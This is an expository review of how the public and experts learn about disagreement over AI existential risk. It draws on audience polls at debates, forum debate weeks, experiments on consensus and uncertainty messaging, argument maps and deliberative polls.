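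The guide's editors say openly that they think advanced AI could cause human extinction. They mostly present opposing views as objections to answer, for example by explaining why people might be unable to switch off a system that misbehaves. This suits a newcomer who has that question, but it lets the worried side decide how the sceptics' case is presented. The editing process does not require a sceptic to approve the objection or to have the last word. A sceptic such as Yann LeCun might put the objection differently, or think the answer misses his point.

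Some pages also go out of date faster than others. An explanation of why machines with very different goals could all resist shutdown may need little revision for years, while an answer about what current AI can do may be wrong within months. Open editing lets people correct a page, but someone still has to notice that it is out of date and take the time to update it.

Arbital, an earlier and more ambitious site, failed in large part because it lacked contributors. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it as a kind of successor to Wikipedia, and Alexei Andreev led the team that built it. A page could have several versions for readers with different backgrounds. The team later added claims on which readers could record their level of agreement or a probability, so that a page would show the spread of opinion as well as the author's view.

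Work on Arbital stopped in 2017. In a post-mortem the following year, Andreev wrote that the team had first focused on explanations of mathematics but found too few people willing to write them. It then turned to online discussion, which did not attract enough users either. Yudkowsky had written much of the material on AI, so the site's tools for showing disagreement had few opposing views to record. In 2025 the online forum LessWrong copied Arbital's pages into its wiki, where members can edit them again.

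## Live debates and polls taken before and after

Organisers of a live debate can poll the audience before and after it, whereas people who write official reports rarely learn whether they changed anyone's mind. The difference between the two polls may show whether opinions changed, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone understood the speakers. Many organisers have also counted the votes too loosely to be sure whether opinions changed.

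### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports one of the more detailed polls, which surveyed the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One of the objections Kestin had collected beforehand was that language models learn from human data, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret what people want.

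Attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5.

About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 of them. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

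The next table divides respondents by how much they said they already knew about the arguments. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior exposure | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

If moves up and down were equally likely, all nine newcomers who moved would go up only once in 512 times, so chance is a poor explanation for their result. The two self-described experts who moved would both go down one time in four, so their result could easily be chance.

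Before the event, people with different levels of exposure gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the average had moved towards Soares's view, but people who had known less beforehand tended to give higher estimates than those who had known more. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the objections. The experts may also simply have heard Soares's case before. The survey asked about prior exposure only at the end, when people who had just found the argument striking may have underrated what they knew beforehand.

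### Six points or twenty

Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds like a much larger change than six points. The median of 89 answers is the 45th when they are put in order. If that answer moves from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, the reported median rises by 20 points, even if most people kept the same answer.

The ranges distort individual changes too. A change from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points, and a change from 41% to 59% counts as none. The lowest range, under 5%, would have hidden most of the dispute in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, because the median estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts both fell within it.

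Like Maya's question in the earlier example, the Harvard question sets aside whatever governments may do, because it assumes that companies are unimpeded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who answered a similar question without that assumption gave a median of 5%. The difference between the questions may explain part of the gap between the researchers and the Harvard audience, though the audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title.

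Both people on stage wrote the study, and nobody was there to argue the opposite case. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to agree with a speaker but don't remove it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's argument from that of spending an hour thinking about extinction. A similar evening with a sceptical author would be a useful comparison. If newcomers moved down by 12 points after that, the result would mainly show that newcomers tend to follow whoever is speaking.

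Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which they interpret as a sign of greater clarity. But a fluent speaker could produce the same pattern in listeners who had misunderstood him. Newcomers gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on the five-point scale, after about an hour on the subject. Nobody asked participants to state Soares's argument or the best reply to it, so the survey did not measure mutual understanding.

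### The Munk Debate

The best-known public vote on AI risk took place on 22 June 2023. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), whose author sympathised with Bengio and Tegmark, describes what happened next.

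The voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email. They first showed a result of 61% to 39%, and later changed it to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The blog Global Nerdy reported a four-point gain for them; rounding could explain the difference. Von Wendt did not know how many people had replied. He also counted the raised hands visible behind the stage in the video and found almost a tie.

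A swing this small could occur without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for the motion and 330 against. If 400 of the supporters and 225 of the opponents answer the email, and all of them vote as before, support falls from 67% to 64%.

A small swing can also hide many changes of mind. If 100 supporters and 70 opponents switch sides, support again falls from 670 to 640, although 170 people have changed their vote. Munk Debates (2023) nevertheless promoted an article about the event with the claim that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. At the start, 92% had said they were willing to change their minds, but the published totals can't show how many did.

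A vote against the motion was also ambiguous, because LeCun and Mitchell opposed it for conflicting reasons and a listener could have been persuaded by either. According to von Wendt, LeCun thought superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future but that people would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought it was not possible that soon.

Von Wendt's article contains better evidence about understanding than the vote does. He had listened closely and agreed with Bengio, yet he reported Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in a comment, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Another reader moved towards Bengio even though he thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, because they had told him nothing new.

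### Lost voters and different audiences

An earlier AI debate also had fewer votes in its second poll. In June 2011, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson continued their argument about a sudden takeoff in AI at an event held by the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first to benefit from an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led by 33 to 32 after it. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011), Hanson plays down the win because people arguing contrarian positions usually gain votes in debates. One reader pointed out that 20 fewer people voted after the debate, while the margin changed by only six votes.

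A debate's result can depend more on who is polled than on the speeches. Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* describes another debate, after which 59% of the room supported the side sceptical of AI's promise and 30% opposed it. In an online poll on the same motion, 40% supported that side and 60% opposed it. Only 144 people voted online, but an organiser could have changed which side appeared to win by publishing only one of the polls.

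### Sliders on a forum

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement, holds debates that last a week instead of an evening. During these debate weeks, readers place their icon on a line between "disagree" and "agree" at the top of the site, and can move it after reading what others have written. Votes are public, but readers don't see the other icons until they ask to, so they can vote before they know the majority view.

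The first of these weeks, in July 2024, was about whether "AI welfare should be an EA priority", where AI welfare means the wellbeing of any AI systems that can suffer or be happy. Tremlett (2024), in *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective*, reports that over 558 people voted and that 53 of them, or about 9%, moved at least a quarter of the way along the line, twice as many as he had hoped. The figure counts moves in either direction, so it doesn't show whether people's views came closer together. Only 30 people named a post that had changed their mind, and his own announcement of the event ranked second among the influential posts.

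A voter's position on the line was hard to interpret. In *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week*, Tremlett (2024) defined a priority as a cause that should receive 5% of the movement's flexible funding and talent. One reader objected that someone who wanted to give the cause 3% might have to vote "strongly disagree" and would appear to oppose it entirely. Tremlett suggested using "half agree" for amounts below 5%, but the reader replied that others could take this as qualified support for the full 5%.

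Tremlett concluded that the next question should be either unambiguous and empirical or clearly about values. Wording remained a problem, and Tremlett (2025) says in *All Forum events I've been involved in retrospective* that a large share of the criticism of debate weeks concerns it. In March 2026 the Forum debated whether AGI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. This time Tremlett (2026) left "AGI" and "goes well" undefined in *AGI & Animals* because he expected their meanings to be part of the dispute.

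The comments attached to the votes show what this did to the results:

- Jim Buhler voted 0%. He did not expect AGI to be bad for animals, but thought that nobody should rely on a belief either way.
- Peter Wildeford voted near the middle, partly because he saw two questions. One was whether the things that make AGI go well for humans would also help animals. The other was what is likely to happen to animals in a world where humans do well for whatever reason.
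- Michael Dickens gave the good outcome for animals about a 70% chance. The announced statement had said "probably", defined as 70%, so he wondered whether he belonged in the exact middle.

The comments correct a misleading impression given by the icons, which on their own suggest that Buhler is the most pessimistic and that the other two have similar doubts. Some comments also explain a change of mind. Adam Kruger moved from slight agreement to slight disagreement after considering that modern technology had been very good for humans but arguably devastating for animals, mainly through factory farming. The EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* page shows the final vote but not how many others changed position.

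### Getting a number and a condition from the speakers

A moderator can clear up some of this confusion before anyone votes. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel started with the disagreement he thought mattered most, how soon extreme superintelligence would arrive, and asked each man for his reasons.

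Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo differed mainly on how likely a "software-only singularity" was. He described this as a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research so much, without more computing power or real-world data, that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. He gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and said that Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel then asked Kokotajlo to defend the higher figure.

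Kokotajlo first corrected Patel, who had introduced him as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo said his view was that people would probably lose control to misaligned AI systems in a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially. The correction took him a few seconds, and it changed the predicted outcome and added a condition. A listener polled on Patel's first version would have voted on a claim that neither speaker made.

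The forecasts remained somewhat ambiguous. In his written summary, Patel describes the 20% and 50% as chances of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which could happen without a software-only singularity, for instance if companies built enough new computing power. If Patel's version is right and no such AI exists by 2029, someone who had trusted both men equally should favour Erdil's view by at least 1.6 to one (80% against at most 50%). If such AI does exist by then, they should favour Kokotajlo's by at least 2.5 to one (at least 50% against 20%).

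Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed on. Both thought that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan. They also found a second crux, which was how well future AI systems will treat people and how far the mostly pleasant behaviour of current systems is evidence of that. A poll on a single motion would not have recorded these agreements or the second crux.

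### What to ask an audience

A better poll for an event like the Munk Debate could fit on one page. The speakers would first write down their own answers to the second and third questions.

1. What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? What would it be if governments passed no new restrictions? (Type a number for each.)
2. What probabilities would each speaker give?
3. Which speakers think superintelligence is possible in the foreseeable future?
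4. What is the best argument for the side you disagree with?
5. What discovery would change your own answer most?

The first question measures convergence, and its two parts separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about governments. The second and third test what people know about the speakers' views. The fourth can serve as a short paraphrase test if a speaker from the side in question judges a sample of the answers without knowing who wrote them or when. The fifth is meant to find cruxes, as the Forum's *Discussion Thread* for the AI welfare week did by asking voters what would change their minds.

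The organisers could pick half the audience at random to answer the questions about the speakers before the debate and have the other half answer afterwards, because asking everyone twice would tell people what to listen for. If 100 people answered at each point, and the share who knew that LeCun thinks superintelligence is possible was 30% before and 55% after, the audience would have learned something, since chance would explain a difference of only about 13 points either way. To show that a debate teaches more than an article, the organisers would still need a randomised trial with a separate group of readers.

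For the first question, each person needs an anonymous code that links their two answers. The organisers can then publish how many people moved in each direction and how those who left early had first answered.

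## Experiments on readers: expert summaries, displays of disagreement and argument maps

Most people learn what experts think about AI from a sentence or two in the news, such as a median forecast or a remark that experts disagree. Researchers have tested how such sentences affect readers, but mostly on economics, climate change and Covid-19. Experts largely agree on some of those subjects, and many of the figures are measurements. Long-run AI risk has neither broad expert agreement nor many measured figures, so some of the results apply to it better than others.

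### Telling the public what economists think

*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared the Chicago panel of economists with the American public on 19 policy statements. The panel had 41 members, and each telephone survey covered about 1,000 households. On average, the share who agreed with a statement differed by 35 percentage points between the two groups. The gap tended to be widest where the economists agreed most with each other.

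For three of the statements, the researchers also ran a survey in which the interviewer first said that nearly all economic experts held a certain view.

| Statement | Economists who agreed | Public | Public after hearing the experts' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel standards for cars | 93% | 23% | 26% |
| The NAFTA trade agreement made Americans better off on average | 95% | 46% | 51% |
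| It is hard to predict stock prices | 100% | 55% | 42% |

The first two answers moved slightly towards the experts and the third moved away. The comparison is between different survey waves, not between people randomly assigned within one survey. A three-point difference between samples of this size can easily arise by chance, though a large effect would have been visible.

Most respondents already knew that fuel standards would make cars more expensive. Sapienza and Zingales asked those who preferred the standards to a fuel tax whether they would switch if the government promised to offset the tax by cutting their other taxes. Only 17% said yes. Of the others, 51% said they did not trust the government to return the money, and 14% said they did not trust experts. Economists who call the tax cheaper probably assume that the government will return the money, so economists and the public were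 judging different policies.

Economists and the public also seem to have read some statements differently. About 92% of the economists agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, the figures were 46% and 43%. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that economists took each statement literally, while the public judged both times whether the stimulus had been a good idea.

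The small effect of the experts' view may not apply to AI risk, where no interviewer could truthfully say that nearly all experts agree. The explanation for that effect is more likely to apply. A reader who learns that the typical expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% may reject the figure because the experts assume strong regulation and the reader does not. Maya and Tom had the same problem, which a summary can prevent by stating what the experts assumed.

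### Ninety-seven per cent of climate scientists

Researchers have studied this kind of message most thoroughly on climate change. *The gateway (mis)belief model* sets out the theory that people who learn that scientists agree first correct their estimate of the agreement, then become more convinced and more worried themselves, and finally give more support to public action.

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is changing the climate. The 10,527 participants were volunteers from online samples, and about two-thirds had a university degree. The researchers report effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary.

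The message had an effect of 0.47 on people's estimates of scientific agreement. This means that a randomly chosen person who read the message would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who did not about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the message did nothing. The effects on people's own beliefs about climate change were between 0.06 and 0.10, and an effect of 0.10 would lower that 63% to about 53%. The effect on worry was 0.05, which could be chance, and the message had no direct effect on support for public action. Earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, gave similar figures for perceived agreement and belief.

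The main criticism is that the largest of these effects may not reflect a change in belief. Someone who has just read "97%" can repeat the number a minute later without believing it, or because they think the researchers want to hear it. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, an experiment on medical cannabis, gives this some support. A message with the 97% figure raised readers' estimates of the share of scientists who agreed by about six percentage points. A message about the evidence made readers more likely to say that a consensus existed, but did not change their estimates of the percentage.

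*Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* replies to the criticism with new analyses of two large datasets, one of them from the 27-country experiment. The dispute continues, and in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, Landrum and Slater describe researchers disagreeing "sometimes vociferously" about how to test such messages. The effects on people's own beliefs are small whichever side is right, and the criticism matters less for them because the message doesn't supply a number to copy.

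Another worry is reactance, the resistance people feel when a message seems to be pushing them. Rode (2022) points out that most studies of reactance do not report the message's total effect on attitudes, which is what matters. In the 27-country experiment, the message corrected misperceptions more among people who distrusted climate scientists and people on the political right, which counts against a general backlash.

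Results also vary by subject. In *When experts matter*, an experiment with 5,087 people in Spain, consensus messages made people more likely to believe that genetically modified organisms are safe, but did not change beliefs about vaccines. Aart van Stekelenburg and his colleagues explained what "scientific consensus" means before telling people what the consensus was. This worked better for genetically modified food than for climate change, according to Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change*. We can't safely predict from these results how readers would respond on AI.

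The finding most relevant to AI may be that readers can learn that experts are divided about as readily as they can learn that experts agree. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, people who read that scientists largely agreed estimated the agreement at 92% on average, compared with about 79% otherwise. People who read that agreement was relatively low estimated it at 67%. Experts often are divided on AI risk, and even the specialists Field surveyed formed two clusters. A summary could therefore teach readers how experts divide without bringing the readers' own views closer together.

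### Ranges and vague warnings

Organisers may worry that publishing a range instead of a single figure will make them look unsure. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read a single figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower. The table shows the combined effects relative to the single figure, as values of *d*.

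| | Range | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range slightly lowered readers' trust in the number and hardly affected their trust in its source, while the vague sentence lowered both more. Adding only "estimated" or "around" didn't make the number seem more uncertain to readers. The researchers then tried the range in a live BBC News article, which gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it no less.

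Forecasts are a closer match for AI than unemployment figures, which have a long record behind them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,309 people in Britain during the first wave of Covid-19. Some participants read a forecast that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, and others also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not lower trust in the forecast or in the people who made it, but a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower did reduce trust in the number.

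This is reassuring about trust but less so about comprehension. Readers who saw the range of 371 to 1,081 rated the forecast as no more uncertain than did readers who saw only 591. The range may have left trust intact partly because people took little notice of it. In one of van der Bles's experiments, halving or doubling the width of a range also did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed.

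In expert estimates of AI risk, the width of the range is often the main result. Ranges of 2% to 4% and 0.1% to 40% describe very different states of knowledge, but these experiments suggest that many readers would respond to both in much the same way. A writer could add a plain explanation, such as "the experts differ by a factor of 400". The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives another reason to do this. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a graph with a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust, while better-educated women were more accepting of it.

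### Showing that experts disagree

A range of estimates can reflect one forecaster's uncertainty or disagreement among several, and readers may respond differently when they learn that it reflects disagreement. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Messages about disagreement or conflicting evidence accounted for most of the negative effects, and none of these messages had a positive main effect. Numerical ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or no effect. One possible reason is that people tolerate ambiguity better than conflict.

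Newer work suggests the harm is small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined the results of 43 articles. Showing disagreement had an effect of −0.12 on attitudes and no significant effect on credibility. Ranges and similar technical uncertainty had an effect of −0.15 on attitudes, which conflicts with the earlier review, but that figure comes from only three studies. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, found that no kind of stated uncertainty had an overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of their 28 studies had null results. Most of those studies used invented communicators, so they are weak evidence about sources that readers already know and like or dislike.

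Gustafson and Rice count an effect as negative if readers believe the message less, find it less credible, or are less willing to follow its advice. Suppose a reader sees the claim that AI will cause mass unemployment within ten years, learns that half of economists reject it, and becomes less sure. Gustafson and Rice would count this as a negative effect, even though the reader is better informed. A drop in belief is usually a real loss for a claim like the human cause of climate change, but it may be what a summary should produce for a disputed forecast. Gustafson and Rice also left out experiments that measured whether readers had understood the message correctly, so their review cannot show whether displays of disagreement improve understanding.

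The effect also depends on the topic and the reader. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) reports an experiment with 2,247 Americans in which disagreement had some negative effects when the topic was climate change, but none when it was food labelling or machinery hazards. A later review by Gustafson and Rice describes two cases in which the same message moved readers in opposite directions. News of a scientific dispute about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. Similarly, telling people that more scientists agreed about environmental policy raised support among those who trusted scientists and lowered it among those who did not, perhaps because near-unanimity looked to them like collusion. An honest summary of a dispute about AI could therefore widen the disagreement between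 worried and sceptical readers.

Readers also care who is disagreeing. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three small experiments in which 320 people read an article with a scientific claim and a critic who rejected it. Participants trusted the original expert more when the critic lacked relevant expertise. This finding is harder to apply to AI because people dispute which expertise is relevant. If a summary sets "AI researchers" against "forecasters", readers may discount the forecasters, but if it calls the same groups "people who build AI" and "people with a record of accurate predictions", they may discount the researchers instead.

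A few experiments have dealt with AI risk itself. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from them. Field's small experiment tested warnings on AI professionals, and Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a book talk and discussion. None of these three projects showed people how experts disagree and then tested whether they could explain the disagreement.

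### Ten forecasts, four summaries

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that, by 2050, someone will use AI to start a pandemic that kills at least a million people. Their answers, in order, are:

0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 36%

The six forecasters with the lowest estimates think that growing and spreading a virus takes laboratory skill that nobody can learn from a chatbot. The other four think AI will soon be able to coach a beginner through each step. An editor could summarise the panel in several ways.

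| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Median | "The median expert puts the chance at 3%." |
| Median and spread | "The median is 3%, and the middle half of the forecasts lie between 1% and 20%." |
| Named quotations | Dr A: "This is science fiction." Dr B: "We are sleepwalking into a disaster." |
| A short case for each side | "Six of the ten say 4% or less, because laboratory work takes skills that AI cannot teach. Four say 10% or more, because they expect AI to coach beginners through it." |

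None of the ten forecasters holds the median view of 3%. The median would be the same if all ten had said 3%, or if the highest forecaster had said 90%. The average is 10%, so an editor who wanted a more alarming number could accurately report that instead.

Adding the spread corrects the impression that the experts agree. The trust experiments suggest that this reduces trust only slightly, though readers may not notice how wide the range is. The spread also leaves out the experts' reasons, so a reader could memorise all three figures and still be unable to answer either side's arguments.

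Quotations show that real people hold these views, and they are probably the easiest form to remember. But two quotations make any dispute look evenly matched. An editor will also be tempted to choose the most colourful ones, which here would come from the forecasters at 0.5% and 36% and contain no argument.

The short case for each side is the only one of the four versions that would let a reader attempt a paraphrase test. It also points to a crux that researchers can investigate by testing whether beginners with an AI assistant succeed at harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. However, the editor has to draw a line between the camps, and the forecasters at 4% and 10% may have more in common with each other than with those at the far ends of their own camps. Combining the short case with the median and the spread would take fewer than 50 words. The experiments described above tested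 single features of a message, so the case for this combination rests partly on judgement. A direct test would give each version to different readers and ask how many of the ten experts chose a figure above 10%, and why the others did not.

### Belief and plausibility

All four summaries start from a single probability per expert, which may not show how much evidence the expert has. An expert who says 1% may have strong evidence that the pandemic will not happen, or may know very little and consider 1% a suitably low guess. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for more than a probability.

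In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is the next roll to show a star?

- Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- Two sides definitely have no star, which leaves four that could. The Plausibility of a star is therefore 4/6.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.

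Belief and Plausibility differ because three sides of the die are unseen. If you turned the die over and looked at them, all three measures would be equal.

To apply this to AI, Lohn divides an expert's judgement into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

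For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, which gives the three answers above. The next table applies the formulas to some of Lohn's examples. The last two examples use the estimates that sceptics and concerned participants gave at the start of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

| Possible expert | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
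| Well informed, at 25% | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Almost wholly ignorant, at 25% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned participant | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

The first two experts would give the same answer in a survey, though one thinks the evidence is complete and the other thinks there is hardly any. The last two have equal Belief, though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much is unknown.

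That last case is only a mathematical possibility. The two groups gave different reasons for their estimates, and Lohn infers from this that their levels of Belief differed too. Nobody asked the participants the extra questions, so their real figures are unknown.

The method has weaknesses, several of which Lohn acknowledges. Experts would still put numbers on things they can't measure, and they have had less practice with these numbers than with probabilities. The probability formula is also very sensitive when ignorance is high. If the nearly ignorant expert lowered N from 0.3% to 0.1%, the probability would jump from 25% to 50%, even though the expert would have learned almost nothing.

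Combining experts' judgements causes more problems. If one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and the rest of each judgement is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, higher than either started with. If the rest is instead certainty that no catastrophe will happen, 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of the combined judgement is agreement on a catastrophe, 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% is agreement on safety, and the remaining 29% is conflict. Yager's rule, a standard method, treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Dempster's rule, also standard, removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which makes both figures 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is not true of people who have read the same papers about AI. Lohn suggests a different method for them, closer to an average.

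Ordinary readers may have trouble with the wording as well. "A catastrophe is 99.7% plausible" sounds like a prediction that one will happen, but it means that almost no evidence rules one out. Lohn notes that such high figures may motivate more aggressive policy. Without an experiment, it is hard to know whether readers would be responding to how little is known or misreading the figure as a sign of danger.

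The most practical part of the proposal, which needs no formulas, is for an interviewer to ask for a probability and then ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't. In the pandemic example, this would distinguish between two forecasters who both say 1%, one who has watched beginners fail in the laboratory and one who has simply never seen the event happen.

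### Argument maps

An argument map usually has the main claim at the top, supporting reasons and objections beneath it, and replies beneath those. Researchers have tested what people learn from reading such maps and from making them.

Christopher Dwyer, Michael Hogan and Ian Stewart gave about 400 psychology students the same argument either as ordinary text or as a map (*The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, 2010). Those who read a map remembered more of the argument but had no clear advantage in comprehension. A map of the AI debate might therefore help readers recall more of the arguments without helping them understand them better.

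Making maps seems to do more. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018), by Simon Cullen, Judith Fan and their colleagues, reports on a 12-week university seminar in which students used software each week to map arguments from philosophy papers and received individual feedback. Their scores on the logical reasoning part of an American law school admission test improved more than those of a comparison group (*d* = 0.71). Markers who did not know which course the students had taken also gave the seminar's final essays higher scores than essays from a parallel lecture course (*d* = 0.87), partly because the seminar students understood the arguments better.

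These are large effects, but the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, and people who choose such a course may be more motivated to improve. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the weekly practice and feedback. Someone who spends ten minutes looking at a finished map of AI risk gets none of that practice.

Users of Kialo, a debating website, can both read argument maps and add to them. A discussion starts with a thesis, and users add claims for and against it, then claims for and against those. They can also rate how much each claim matters. A visitor to a discussion about AI and extinction can find the reply to a particular objection much faster than in a long comment thread, and can add a reply if there isn't one.

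A tree like this separates claims from the people who make them, which helps readers judge an argument but doesn't help them understand an opponent. Tom could learn every branch supporting the view that AI is dangerous without finding out which ones persuade Maya. She may think half of them are bad arguments. Her real reason may be one that other users rated as unimportant, or a combination of claims from different branches. The classroom tests do not measure this kind of understanding, because a student can map a philosopher's argument perfectly without being able to predict how the philosopher would answer an objection.

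Luca Iandoli, Ivana Quinto and their colleagues asked groups to discuss and predict the price of a commodity using an ordinary forum, an argument-mapping tool, or a mapping tool with added information about the other users. *On Online Collaboration and Construction of Shared Knowledge* (2016) reports that, on several measures of the users' experience, collaboration got worse as the tools offered less conversation and less information about the other participants.

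## Experiments on mediated discussion, with human and AI mediators

In a mediated discussion, people with different views exchange them under a set procedure, managed by a person or software. Someone who reads a summary or an argument map alone, by contrast, can't ask the other side a question. Researchers have run trials of mediated discussions, including some about AI policy, with thousands of members of the public, but very few with experts.

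### Deliberative polls on AI

A deliberative poll aims to find out what the public would think about an issue if they had time to learn about it and discuss it. The organisers survey a random or nationally representative sample, give it balanced briefing materials, and divide it into small moderated groups. Each group discusses the arguments for and against proposals and sends questions to a panel of experts who disagree. Everyone then answers the survey again. In the better studies, a control group answers both surveys without joining the discussions, which shows how much opinions would have changed anyway.

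The method has improved feelings between opponents on other subjects. In 2019, about 500 American voters spent a long weekend in Texas discussing immigration, health care and other divisive issues, and Democrats and Republicans both felt warmer towards the other party afterwards. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has since run several such polls on AI.

| Poll | Took part | Control group |
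|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, October 2023 (Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States) | 1,545 | 1,108 |
| AI agents, October 2024 (India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey) | About 900 | About 1,000 |
| A Colorado law on AI that makes decisions about people, October 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | 273 nationally, 67 in Colorado |
| AI agents, November 2025 (United States, India) | 503 | None mentioned |

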